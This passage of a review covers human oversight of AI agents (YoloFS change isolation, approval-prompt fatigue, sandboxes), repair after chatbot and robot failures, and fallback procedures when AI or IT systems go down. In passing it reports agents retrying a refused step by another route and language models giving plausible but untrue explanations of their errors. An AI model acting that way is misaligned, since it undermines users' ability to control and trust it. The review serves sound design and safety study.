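A system can also keep an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that does this. The agent works as usual and sees its own changes, while the original files stay unchanged. After each command, the software lists the files it created, changed or deleted, and the agent can go back a step. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or rejects them; the agent cannot accept them itself.

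The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Anthropic's Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, for example when a script copied the source files to a new folder and deleted the originals. The real files were still safe in those cases, but only until the user approved the changes.

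The projects had 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to see in the list. A real session might change hundreds of files, and a tired reviewer could miss an important one. Separate storage also does nothing about information the agent has read and passed on.

### What approval prompts cost

The most common protection is to ask the user before each risky action. The question comes before the harm, so it can cover even actions that nobody could undo. But this protection depends on the user reading the question, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier research in which few people paid attention to permission screens when they installed an app.

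Yan tested prompts on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The agent's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond them. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model let some actions through and sent the rest to the user. The third group set their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

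| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| An AI model first, then the user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

So even the people who saw every action approved about two in five of the actions they had not asked for. Some of these approvals were reasonable. Most people allowed the agent to phone the airport and confirm a flight, which is harmless and might be useful. But 12 of the 34 people in that group also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read their private messages.

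Writing rules did not help because people rarely used them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was waiting for an answer, and then they mostly said yes. Yan found that the group that wrote rules let through more unrequested actions than either of the other two, though some of its members joined in a later recruitment round that did not assign people at random. Nothing real was at stake in any of the three groups, which may have made people careless, but they also had at most 18 prompts to answer and no other work to distract them.

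At the first group's pace of about eight seconds a decision, 100 prompts would take 13 minutes. Zhong and colleagues report that some users face hundreds in a real session and respond by turning on a setting that approves everything. That setting played a part in 80 of their 290 reports. In another 31, the prompt lacked the information the user needed. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

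In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeatedly approving an agent's actions can be a sign of fatigue. Software that learns from those approvals to stop asking would then treat the user's tiredness as standing permission, which the user may not want to give. They recommend that prompts make clear whether the user can reverse an action, and that users be able to reject a whole approach, because refusing one step often leads the agent to try another way of doing the same thing.

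Designers can reduce the number of prompts by making more actions safe to take without one. A sandbox restricts which files and services an agent's commands can reach. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut its prompts by 84%, so a person might read the ones that remain. A sandbox protects only what is outside it, so the agent can still ruin the project it is working on unless there is also a way to roll back its changes. On 112 simple file tasks, YoloFS averaged 0.4 interruptions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and completed 99% of the tasks.

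Sorting actions by whether the user can undo them, to decide which need a prompt, did not reduce the number of prompts in the one large test so far. Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to records of 1,209 ordinary agent runs. Their system would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a rule of asking before every change. Saving copies of files first removed only one prompt. This is probably because the tasks involved bookings, payments and messages, where most changes affect someone other than the user.

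For actions that can't be undone, the agent can prepare the work and leave the last step to the user. An agent that writes ten emails and saves them as drafts has done nothing irreversible, and the user can read all ten together before sending any. The same approach works for a shopping basket or a payment that the bank holds until the evening. It takes longer, and it doesn't work for tasks that have to happen while the user is asleep.

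## Repair by untrained users of chatbots and robots

People whose chatbot misreads a request, or whose household robot stops in the middle of the kitchen, usually have no procedure to follow, unlike the crew of Air France 447, who had one although neither co-pilot called for it. These users also usually have no training or manual within reach, and they have little idea of how the system works. *Helping or watching it happen* notes that users often have to infer the cause of a robot's failure from how it behaves and what they expect of robots. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) cites research suggesting that even trained roboticists often cannot tell what caused a symptom.

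Untrained users have the advantage of knowing what they were trying to do. They also tend to have more time than a pilot in a stall, so a system that gives them the right information can often get useful help from them.

### When a chatbot misreads a request

Conversation researchers use "repair" to mean repeating, rephrasing and the other ways people sort out trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Conversations with chatbots have often needed repair. At one large insurance company, 5,668 of 21,736 customer messages to a chatbot, or about 26%, led to breakdowns.

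Before language models took over, a typical customer service chatbot matched each message to one item on a fixed list of requests. It gave every item a confidence score, and it registered a breakdown when all the scores were below a threshold. Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Resilient Chatbots*, compared eight things it could do next. In one of their examples, a customer wants to add a daughter to a credit card, and the chatbot takes this as a request to add a new card:

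| Strategy | What the chatbot does | A drawback that participants mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Acts on its best guess and starts adding a card | It begins an unwanted process without checking |
| Ask again | Says that it did not understand and repeats its opening question | The user gets nothing to work with |
| Show what it understood | Asks whether the customer wants to add a credit card | There is one more message to read and answer |
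| Offer options | Lists likely requests, with "none of the above" at the end | There is more to read, and it feels unnatural |
| Explain | Points out the words it relied on, or a word it did not recognise | It looks incompetent if the word is a common one |
| Pass to a human | Transfers the customer to a member of staff | The customer may have to wait |

The "explain" row combines three of the eight strategies. The 203 participants read pairs of scripted conversations about banking, shopping or travel and chose the chatbot they preferred, which gave 1,624 comparisons. The researchers ranked the strategies with the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each one a strength. A strategy with strength a should be chosen over one with strength b in a/(a + b) of their comparisons, so a strategy with strength 3 should be chosen over one with strength 1 three times out of four.

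Offering options ranked above every other strategy. Participants liked having less to type, and some valued "none of the above" as a way out. Pointing out the unrecognised word ranked second. Passing the customer to a human ranked last when the customer's second attempt worked, but second when that attempt failed, even though the human in the script could not solve the problem immediately either.

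These preferences are between conversations that other people had supposedly had. The script fixed the outcome and gave the customer the same second message whatever the chatbot did, so no strategy could affect whether the repair worked. A real list of options may also leave out the customer's request.

*Conversational repair strategies to cope with errors and breakdowns* (2023) compared three of these strategies in an online experiment with 150 people and found that transferring the customer to a human helped trust most. The type of error made no significant difference, but participants' comments suggested that the best repair might depend on the request. This is plausible, because a list of options doesn't help when the chatbot cannot answer the question.

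Asbjørn Følstad and Cameron Taylor tested the most popular strategy, admitting uncertainty and suggesting alternatives, on a customer service chatbot. Foosherian, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2022) report in *Break, Repair, Learn, Break Less* that the chatbot answered the wrong question significantly less often, but that the strategy had no major effect on how the conversations went or ended. Avoiding wrong answers is still worthwhile, even though it doesn't give customers the answers they need.

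### Who should do the learning

After a successful repair, the chatbot, the user or both can learn from it so that the same breakdown does not happen again. Foosherian and colleagues asked 26 workers at three factories who should do the learning. Workers often have their own names for machines and defects, while the chatbot knows only the official terms. In the study's scripted conversations, the chatbot offered options and the worker picked the right one. The chatbot then promised to learn the worker's phrase, asked the worker to use the official term in future, or did both.

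The Bradley-Terry estimates were as follows:

- Workers would choose shared learning over doing all the learning themselves 61.3% of the time.
- They would choose to leave it all to the chatbot over doing it all themselves 60.7% of the time.
- They would choose shared learning over leaving it to the chatbot 50.6% of the time, which is almost an even split.

The paper reports all three results as highly significant, but a near-even split among 26 people cannot be. Even 61% is only about 16 of the 26, and 26 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about one time in three. The study is weak evidence that workers dislike having to do all the learning, and it gives no reason to think they would rather share the learning with the chatbot than leave it all to the chatbot.

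No chatbot learned anything during the study, so the study could not test whether teaching users the official terms or teaching the chatbot users' phrases prevents more breakdowns. Users can remember only so many terms, and may hit a rare breakdown several times before they learn to avoid it. A chatbot that adopts every phrase it receives will also adopt users' mistakes, so a person or another system has to check what it learns.

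In a randomised field experiment at a large insurance company, a chatbot and its customers worked through misunderstandings together. The results suggest that this can resolve more breakdowns than leaving the repair to either one alone. This is stronger evidence than stated preferences because the participants were real customers who needed an answer.

### What language models changed

Current chatbots based on large language models handle unexpected wording much better, so the factory workers' problem is less common. But a language model can produce a fluent answer to almost any message, including one it has misread. The low score that used to trigger a repair is often missing, so the user has to notice the problem instead.

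*Repair as Representational Work* (2026), a study of programming with AI, observes that earlier research mostly treated the chatbot as the one making repairs, whereas in programming with AI the user makes them. It draws on Donald Norman's 1986 distinction between the gulf of execution, the difficulty of getting a system to do what you want, and the gulf of evaluation, the difficulty of telling what it has done. Research on prompting has addressed the first, but the second has received far less attention, even though AI now produces work that is much longer and harder to inspect than a chatbot's reply. The study also describes output that the user has received but cannot yet use. For example, someone might have correct code but not know where it belongs in their project.

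The older strategies also work differently with a language model. An older chatbot could highlight the words behind its decision using the same program that had made the decision. A language model asked why it went wrong generates an explanation that may sound plausible without describing the real cause. It may also offer options it can't carry out, whereas the older chatbot offered only things it could do. But it can ask about the exact part of a request that is unclear.

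*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compared users' preferences among routine, empathic and explanatory apologies from language model chatbots. A well-chosen apology may make a correction easier to accept, but the user still has to check whether the new answer is right.

In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew 14 principles from 106 papers published since 2019. Three concern failure: sharing the work of repair, fitting the recovery to the type of failure, and combining an explanation with an acknowledgement of the mistake. They argue that findings from before language models still apply because they reflect the relationship between people and agents rather than the technology. This is convincing for general advice, such as letting users correct a misreading, but less so for strategies that need the system to detect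 its own confusion. The principle of shared repair also rests mainly on evidence from the 26 factory workers.

Zhu and colleagues rated nine current products against the principles on a scale from −2 to +2. ChatGPT had the highest average score, 1.14, and the companion chatbot Character.ai had the lowest, −0.36. The scores reflect the researchers' judgement of how closely the products follow the principles and do not measure how often users recover from a failure.

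### From a robot's failure to a fix

Honig and Oron-Gilad reviewed 52 studies of people dealing with robot failures and described the stages a person goes through. Suppose that a home robot's wheel jams while its owner is cooking:

1. The robot gives some sign of trouble, such as a warning or a visible symptom. Some faults, such as missing data, produce no obvious sign.
2. The owner notices and pays attention for long enough to take it in. A noisy kitchen or a visitor can prevent this.
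3. The owner works out what the sign means by comparing it with what they remember of the robot's normal behaviour.
4. They fit this into what they believe about the robot. If they think that it stops to save its battery, they will leave it alone.
5. They care enough to act, even if only by calling a technician.
6. They choose what to do, often taking the first idea that seems good enough.
7. They do it, perhaps pressing the wrong button.

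A block at one stage can prevent the later stages from happening. For example, clear instructions for freeing the wheel don't help an owner who never heard the beep. Honig and Oron-Gilad adapted the model from research on how people process warnings, and they say nobody has yet established whether it can predict how well people will handle a particular robot's failures. It is useful mainly as a checklist for finding where a recovery went wrong.

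Research on warnings suggests starting with a short sound, which draws attention, and following it with text, which people can reread. The text can appear in a phone app. In one experiment, inexperienced people supervised robots while doing another task, and an app helped them find solutions and divide their time better than lights and buttons did. But a phone draws the user's eyes away from the robot, which is dangerous if the robot may still move.

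### Instructions people can use on the spot

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested what an explanation needs to contain. They showed 70 people simulations of a robot that tried to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter and failed. The participants had to identify the cause and choose a solution. Some got no explanation, and the others got one of four kinds. When the object was hidden behind something, for example, the explanation could contain:

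- only the failed action, that the robot could not find the object
- the failed action and the reason, that the object was hidden from view
- the failed action and the last step that had worked, that the robot had finished scanning the area
- all three

People identified the cause of a failure significantly better when the explanation gave the reason for it than when they got no explanation or were told only which action had failed. Giving the reason also helped them choose a solution, compared with no explanation. Mentioning the last successful step helped with both tasks, presumably because it ruled out everything before that point. The full explanation was especially useful for faults inside the robot, which people could not see.

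In a second experiment, 41 people watched failures in an office. Explanations written by a neural network helped them about as much as those written by the researchers, although groups of 12 to 15 people are too small to rule out a moderate difference. In both experiments, each failure had a single known cause, and participants only had to choose the right solution. A real robot may not be able to detect whether its camera or its arm is at fault, and its owner also has to carry out the repair, such as by reaching behind the cereal boxes to move the carton.

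A robot's request for help also has to be specific. Honig and Oron-Gilad describe a study in which vague questions confused people because they could not tell which part of their instruction the robot had failed to interpret. In another study, people helped faster and more accurately when the robot stated exactly what it needed than when it made a general request. For example, a robot could say "Please move the blue box off the charging plate" instead of "Navigation error" so that the person knows what to do.

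One robot in the review gave different messages for different types of failure. It explained hardware faults and asked for help, asked the user to reset it when it behaved unexpectedly, and told the user to contact a technician when its software broke down. All the participants coped without outside help, but this result alone does not show how many would have coped without the messages.

### What people like and what gets the task done

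People do not always want the information that would help them fix a robot. *Oh, Sorry, I Think I Interrupted You* (2024) asked users of a robot well-being coach how it should respond to 12 kinds of mistake that they had suggested themselves, such as asking generic questions. They could choose more than one response:

| Response | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Brief apology | 48 |
| Nothing | 32 |
| Empathic response | 15 |
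| Instructions | 10 |
| Technical explanation | 6 |

This is compatible with the work of Das and colleagues, because a coaching session can continue after a clumsy question, but the milk carton stays on the table until somebody works out what is wrong. A robot should therefore explain a failure in detail when the user has to act on it, and otherwise keep the interruption short.

Several studies in Honig and Oron-Gilad's review found that people's opinions of a robot did not match how they performed or behaved with it. In one, people who played reasoning and memory games against a robot enjoyed playing more when it made mistakes, but performed worse. In others, a robot's errors made people rate it as less trustworthy, but they still followed its instructions. In simulated emergencies, most people followed a robot that had already behaved erratically. People may therefore keep relying on a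 faulty system even when they report trusting it less.

Similarly, an online survey about service robots found that an apology made the robot seem more competent, compensation increased satisfaction with the service the most, and offering alternatives made customers more willing to use the robot again. Only the alternatives could have given customers what they came for. Restoring trust can do harm if the fault is still there, because the user may check for errors less.

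Helping people finish the task also seems to improve their opinions. In all but one scenario in two surveys described in the review, people reacted better to a robot's failure when the robot helped them finish the task. In an experiment with 257 users of a customer service chatbot, a breakdown affected users' trust and emotions, but both recovered after a later task succeeded. Designers who measure only satisfaction may miss unfinished tasks, so they need to record completion separately.

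### Second attempts in a nuclear glovebox

Even trained operators have difficulty finding the cause of a failure. A nuclear glovebox is a sealed cabinet in which operators handle radioactive material through thick built-in gloves. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026) discusses robots that sort waste in these cabinets while the operators stay at a distance. Nobody knows exactly what is in a canister until it is open, and the cabinet windows are small and often cloudy.

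A robot that grips a sharp object badly can tear its protective sleeve, exposing its insides to radiation, or even breach the cabinet's containment. The right recovery depends on why the grip was bad. If the arm drifted slightly because of noise in a motor, a small correction may be enough, but a failed motor needs repair or replacement. If the camera could not see the sharp edge, the robot needs a view from another angle.

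Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin use a calculation to illustrate the value of recovery. If a system fails at 5% of its tasks, and 5% of its attempts to recover also fail, then 0.25% of tasks end in failure (0.05 × 0.05). Out of 10,000 tasks, the system would initially fail at 500 and recover from all but 25 of those failures. The percentages are illustrative, and the paper reports no experiment.

The calculation assumes that recovery is as likely to succeed as a first attempt at an average task, but tasks that have already failed once tend to be harder than average. A cloudy window that hid a sharp edge the first time will probably hide it again. If hard cases like this raise the failure rate of recovery to 40%, both attempts fail on 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, or 2%, of tasks. That is 200 failures out of 10,000 tasks, eight times as many as before.

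Further attempts may then add little. Suppose 184 of the 500 failures are hard cases that repetition cannot solve, and recovery fails in 5% of the other 316. About 200 failures remain after one recovery attempt (184 + 16). About 185 remain after a second, whereas the simple sum would leave one. Moving the camera could help more than trying again, because it changes what made the cases hard.

Recovery also starts only if a person or a system notices the failure. If one failure in ten goes unnoticed, 50 of the original 500 never get a recovery attempt. If recovery then works for 95% of the other 450, about 73 failures remain in total, nearly three times the 25 in the simple sum.

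### Passing the problem to a person

A member of support staff can make the next attempt different, because they may have information and powers that the chatbot lacks. That works only if the transfer gives them what Google PAIR recommends for anyone taking over: the situation, the next step and how to do it. Suppose that a passenger's surname is misspelt on a plane ticket and an airline's chatbot cannot correct it. It should pass on:

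- what the passenger wants, in their own words
- how the chatbot interpreted the request, and what it has already tried
- any action it has taken, such as cancelling the old ticket, so that nobody repeats it or overlooks it
- which identity checks the passenger has passed
- the deadline, such as a flight at seven the next morning

A full transcript contains most of this, but a busy person may not read forty messages. A summary is quicker to read, but a language model can leave out the cancelled ticket or invent a detail. The chatbot can ask the passenger to correct the summary before sending it, and attach the transcript in case of doubt. The person who receives the case also needs permission to change the name, or the passenger will have to explain everything again to someone else.

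The preferences that Ashktorab and colleagues recorded suggest offering a transfer to a person once a repair has failed. But a passenger with an urgent problem should not have to wait for a repair to fail, so the option to reach a person needs to be visible from the start.

Often nobody answers when a chatbot transfers a user to staff. The office may be closed, or a fault may have sent every customer to the same queue, as happened to Waymo's remote assistants during the San Francisco blackout. Before transferring anyone, the chatbot should check whether staff are available and tell the user the likely wait. If nobody is available, it can save the case, give the user a reference number and a time for a reply, and explain what they can safely do meanwhile. The company also needs a rule that reassigns an unanswered case before the deadline. Otherwise, a ticket can go unread, or staff can close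 it without a reply, as Lovable did with the report of its exposed app.

A robot's failure may also leave its user stranded. In *Expect the Unexpected*, Honig and Oron-Gilad (2021) imagine Maggie, an 85-year-old at a shopping centre with a robot that carries her belongings. A sensor fails, the robot can no longer detect obstacles, and its self-test finds nothing wrong. Maggie can't carry either the robot or all her shopping home. If the robot started a fire, worried owners of the same model might overwhelm the company's call centre, and she might not get through.

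Honig and Oron-Gilad suggest planning for help from people besides the manufacturer's staff. The robot could call the support team itself, so that Maggie does not have to find the number. It could also contact a security guard, who could put her shopping in a trolley and store the robot until a technician arrives. Or it could contact her daughter, who could collect them both. This raises privacy questions, such as whom the robot may contact and what it may tell them. The robot would also have to be easy for the guard to move and light enough for her daughter to lift into a car.

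## Working without the AI: outages, withdrawn products and drills

An organisation can prepare for losing a system in ways that the owner of a single robot cannot. It can adopt a downtime procedure, a written and practised way of working while a system is unavailable, and keep forms and phone numbers ready. Hospitals know most about downtime because patients keep arriving when the computers stop. Few of the systems they have lost were AI, but staff who lose an AI tool face much the same problem of doing a computer's work by hand.

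### A downtime procedure, step by step

Take an invented clinic where an AI tool sorts 600 patient messages a day by urgency. Its downtime procedure might run as follows:

1. **Trigger.** Staff stop using the tool if it has not responded for 15 minutes, or if a nurse finds two urgent messages in one day that it marked as routine.
2. **Declaration.** The nurse in charge of the shift can switch to manual sorting without asking the manager or the supplier.
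3. **Remaining tools.** Messages still reach an ordinary inbox. Nurses have a printed list of urgent symptoms, and a recorded message asks patients with those symptoms to phone.
4. **Records.** For each message, a nurse writes the time, the patient's name and date of birth, and the decision on a numbered sheet.
5. **Time limit.** The clinic knows how many days it can continue before it needs more staff or has to turn work away.
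6. **Return.** Somebody checks the tool on recent messages before anyone relies on it again, enters the paper records, and makes sure that no message went unanswered.

The time limit depends on how fast the backlog grows. If a nurse needs two minutes to sort a message, 600 messages a day take 20 hours of work. Two nurses working eight hours each can sort 480, so the backlog grows by 120 a day and reaches 360 after three days. The clinic can keep going indefinitely only if it adds four hours of nursing time a day or cuts sorting time to 1.6 minutes a message.

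A trigger has to be specific, because people tend to wait for a broken system to come back. In 2016 a large English hospital lost its electronic pathology system for three weeks. The system handled about 2,000 samples a day. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021), in *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, interviewed 16 of the hospital's staff, who felt that it had underestimated the outage at first, partly because small IT failures were so common. The hospital had no agreed crisis plan, so managers had to write one while doing their usual jobs.

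The second trigger in the clinic's procedure covers silent failures, when somebody has to switch off a system that appears to work. People hesitate to do that without clear authority. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology*, a study of expert opinion in western Austria, calls for explicit responsibility for such "go/no-go" decisions, tested procedures and a structured check of the records afterwards.

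The remaining tools should include a list of emergency phone numbers stored outside email, which may be inaccessible. Microsoft's *Service incident mitigation strategies* advises customers who send emergency alerts through its email service to send them by phone and text message too, and to include backup contact details in every alert. Phones can also fail, and after a mobile network outage one healthcare organisation gave selected staff a second connection from a different phone company.

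### What hospitals learned from losing their computers

*Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* (Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms, 2019) provides the best comparison of fallback methods. In November 2017 a Swedish county planned to take its electronic health records offline for 44 hours to install an update. The new version then broke down, and three emergency departments spent a total of 96 hours without the records. The comparison was possible because the researchers were already measuring staff workload there for another purpose.

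All three departments wrote their notes on paper. They differed in how they kept track of which patients were in the department and what each was waiting for:

| Hospital | How staff tracked patients | Extra staff | Median stay, normally | Median stay, in downtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linköping (regional trauma centre) | Spreadsheet on the local network | A doctor, a nurse and an assistant nurse | 3 h 56 min | 4 h 15 min |
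| Norrköping (city) | No replacement | One doctor in the daytime | 3 h 34 min | 4 h 50 min |
| Motala (rural) | Whiteboard | One doctor in the daytime, for triage | 2 h 47 min | 2 h 51 min |

The four-minute difference at Motala was not statistically significant. At Norrköping, which had no substitute for the tracking screen, stays grew by 76 minutes and the number of patients per bed rose from 0.71 to 1.59. Arrivals did not increase, so the crowding came from slower work.

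The whiteboard may have helped, but three departments are too few to prove it. Motala is also the smallest of the three, and its staff can see most of the department from one place. Linköping brought in an extra team. Wretborn and colleagues add that staff had more than a month's notice of the planned part and had just been using the backup routines, so an unprepared hospital might do worse.

Patients at Motala did not wait longer, but staff workload increased. The share of workload ratings of 4 or more on a six-point scale rose from 23% to 41% there, and from 29% to 38% at Linköping. Staff at Norrköping were too stretched to collect ratings. A department that reports only waiting times could conclude that its fallback has no drawbacks, and then find after a week that its staff are exhausted.

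The breakdown was probably preventable. The servers lacked the capacity to run the new version, and a full-scale test would most likely have shown this. Clinical staff had suggested one, but the organisation had turned it down for lack of resources.

Delays in the operating theatre seem smaller. In a study cited in *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, surgical patients whose care coincided with records downtime spent 10% longer in the operating room than those whose care did not, and 4% longer in hospital afterwards. For a two-hour operation, that means about 12 more minutes. A surgical team already has its patient and a plan for the day, whereas an emergency department has to find out who has just arrived.

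Errors are harder to measure than delays, because downtime also disables many of the checks that would catch them. Suppose a laboratory handles 2,000 samples a day, staff normally mislabel one in 1,000, and the computer catches 90% of those mistakes. One wrong label gets through every five days. If copying by hand during downtime triples the mistakes and nothing catches them, six get through every day, which is 30 times as many.

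The English hospital's own review of incident reports found that the three-week outage had harmed nobody. But staff who are too busy to sit down may not report every incident, and interviews suggest that some patients were treated unnecessarily. A pathologist described a patient who received unnecessary treatment, though was not harmed, after the usual computer checks on samples had lapsed. A junior doctor thought that some patients had probably received fluids they didn't need, because staff couldn't look up whether an abnormal blood result was normal for that person.

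Senior and junior doctors disagreed about how much the missing tests mattered. Consultants had trained when fewer tests were available, and many were content to rely on the patient's history and their own judgement. One surgeon welcomed a return to "clinical intuition and common sense". Junior doctors had never worked that way and lacked the authority to decide that a test was unnecessary. They pointed out that some consultants were uneasy too. A hospital that relies on older staff to remember how things used to work will lose that fallback as they retire. Bainbridge reported in 1983 that people had the same fear about process plants.

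The hospital coped partly by reducing its workload. The laboratory had relied on computers for 30 years and could not process 2,000 samples a day on paper, so the hospital asked doctors to send only urgent requests. Surgeons followed a flow chart showing which operations could go ahead. They postponed operations likely to need a blood transfusion unless the patient's life was at risk, and moved others to later in the day to leave time to find blood. Surgeons, who had this guidance from the start, saw little danger to patients, but several staff on the medical wards thought luck and overtime had prevented a major incident.

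### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers, which crashed and kept restarting. The failure did not involve AI. CrowdStrike could not repair the machines over the internet, so someone had to fix each one in person.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%. The researchers were already monitoring the hospitals for cyberattacks, using software that tried to contact their systems over the internet every few hours and recorded which ones answered. Of the 1,098 affected services, at least 239 dealt directly with patient care, including access to health records, scans and fetal monitoring. Most of the rest were irrelevant to patients, such as donation pages, or could not be identified.

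Where researchers could time recovery by scanning hospitals' internet addresses, 58% of the disruptions ended within six hours, but about 8% lasted more than 48 hours. A six-hour fallback plan would have been enough for most of these hospitals but not for the others, and none of them could have known at the start how long its disruption would last.

These figures measure system outages, not harm to patients. A hospital whose records could not be reached from outside may still have had a working copy inside, and others could have lost their bedside computers without it being detectable from the internet. The study covers only hospitals that use Epic's records software.

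Downtime after a deliberate attack usually lasts much longer. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average at more than 24 days, at a cost of about US$10 million. Attacks can also disable things that people don't usually think of as computer systems. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* describes a French hospital that cancelled operations because it could no longer verify which instruments were sterile. The review also collected social media posts in which staff elsewhere reported losing track of patients when the bed monitoring system failed, and being unable to open doors.

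### When the lost tool is an AI

Few studies have measured what happens when a hospital loses a clinical AI tool while everything else keeps working. The colonoscopy study from Poland comes closest. It recorded how well doctors performed without the AI after they had got used to it, but during scheduled examinations rather than an outage.

The loss of an AI tool could be harder to notice than the loss of health records. For example, a hospital might use software that moves scans showing bleeding in the brain to the top of a radiologist's list. If the software stops, the list still fills up, but in order of arrival. An urgent scan that arrives last in a queue of 40 then waits about four hours if the radiologist reads ten an hour. Before the hospital had the software, the doctor who ordered the scan would have phoned the radiologist. The downtime procedure has to bring back that phone call,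 and someone has to notice that the software has stopped.

### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

At about 5:25 p.m. GMT on 12 November 2026, users around the world began to report that they had lost access to Microsoft's Outlook email and Teams meeting software. The outage also affected Copilot, the company's AI assistant, and eased after more than 24 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft Outlook, Teams outage eases after over a day; recovery timeline uncertain* (2026).

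AI did not cause the Microsoft outage. Microsoft's statement, quoted in Windows Central's *"We are deeply sorry" Microsoft apologizes for major outage*, describes a technical issue "not related to cyber or AI / agents". An earlier network upgrade had introduced a fault, which surfaced after a more recent change. Microsoft later said that three separate problems had coincided, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

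AI contributed indirectly to some other outages that month. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a US senator's office linked failures at several banks and the National Security Agency to badly applied security patches. AI models had been finding flaws faster than staff could test the fixes. If that continues, organisations will need their downtime procedures more often even when their AI works perfectly.

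Firms that lost Microsoft's services mostly went back to the telephone. Traders in Singapore made calls and those in Tokyo also used fax machines, according to 凤凰网's *微软服务宕机，金融圈退回了“传真机时代”* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg. One trader said that something he could settle by email in a second could take several minutes. Buying and selling went on almost as usual, but the written confirmations that the back office needs to settle trades piled up. A derivatives manager in Spain found it harder to keep track of conversations spread over phones and chat rooms.

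Using an old method also takes skill. Butcher's *Without emails, junior traders had a horrible experience of forgotten processes* quotes a Hong Kong trader in their twenties who handled faxed confirmations and had to "double and triple check" options' expiry dates. A former head of currency trading recalled that typing errors in faxes used to cause wrong trades. Some firms stopped doing complicated deals, which is often the right fallback when a mistake would cost more than a day's delay.

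Public services managed in a similar way. Local parts of Britain's National Health Service switched to other IT systems or paper records. London's Metropolitan Police had trouble with some online crime reports but could still respond to calls. Organisations that ran Microsoft's software on their own servers were "somewhat spared", according to The Straits Times, but a working mail server was little help in reaching customers whose own mailboxes were down. Kerner (2026), in *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack*, concludes that recovery plans must cover dependencies outside a company's own systems.

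AI tools also depend on other services. OpenAI and Anthropic both had problems with the connectors that link their products to Microsoft's. An agent that answers customers' emails can be working properly but have no mail to read. A company that planned to email instructions to all staff if it lost Copilot would have lost Copilot and email at the same time.

Microsoft restored the service in stages and checked that it was stable at each one, which took longer. *Microsoft 365 Outage* (Millward, 2026) reports that on the Friday evening, more than 30 hours after Microsoft began investigating, the company was still monitoring the backlog of messages before declaring the problem resolved. No email was lost, but Office Watch advised people to check that anything important they had sent on those two days had arrived. A firm that had confirmed a trade by fax on Friday morning also had to make sure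 nobody booked it again when the delayed email arrived.

### A test of 72 hours without AI

Most organisations that say they can go back to manual work have never tried it. One author has therefore proposed that institutions should have to prove they can run for 72 hours without AI while keeping errors within an agreed limit. In chemical plants, the proposal's main example, AI mostly advises operators or adjusts settings, and separate safety systems can shut down a unit within seconds to tens of seconds. The greater danger is therefore that nobody can run the plant after it has stopped safely, rather than that it explodes.

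The author suggests three measures:

- the time to safe manual control, with an example target of having the unit stable within 30 minutes
- the rate of errors while people work without AI
- the share of staff who have taken part in a drill with the AI switched off

The rest of the plan resembles the clinic's procedure above. Operators at the controls could declare an AI emergency themselves if instruments show a problem or something seems wrong. Shift supervisors would decide how long to keep the AI off. Security staff would investigate but could not veto an urgent safety decision.

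The author describes a hypothetical tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an emergency without touching any equipment. An AI that has optimised a distillation column for three years begins to give erratic advice, and the operators switch it off. They expect to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes but realise that they would need considerably longer. One junior operator has never run the column without the AI and has only seen it done in training slides. The author invented the plant and the result, so the exercise shows what to look for but is not evidence that real operators would be slow. The English laboratory and the trader with the fax machine are better evidence that people can lose an old way of working, or never learn it.

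The choice of 72 hours is somewhat arbitrary. It would have covered the Microsoft outage and nearly all the CrowdStrike disruptions that Tully's team could time, but not the three weeks without pathology results or an average cyberattack. An organisation could instead set two targets, to keep everything going for a few days and to keep only essential work going for a month.

The measures could also mislead. In a plant with five crews of equal size, 80% of the staff may have done a drill while one crew has never done any, and the AI may fail on that crew's night shift. The time staff take to reach manual control is more informative, provided that they did not choose the date of the test. For some work, no test could succeed because staff could not take over at all. If an AI system reads a million transactions a day for signs of fraud, the bank has to decide beforehand which payments to delay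 and which to let through unchecked if the system fails.

### Bringing the AI back

Under the proposal, engineers would find out why the AI had failed, check its data and models, and get formal approval before switching it back on. The AI would then return in advisory mode, making recommendations while people continued to run the unit and compared its choices with theirs. Managers would monitor whether operators could still correctly disagree with its recommendations.

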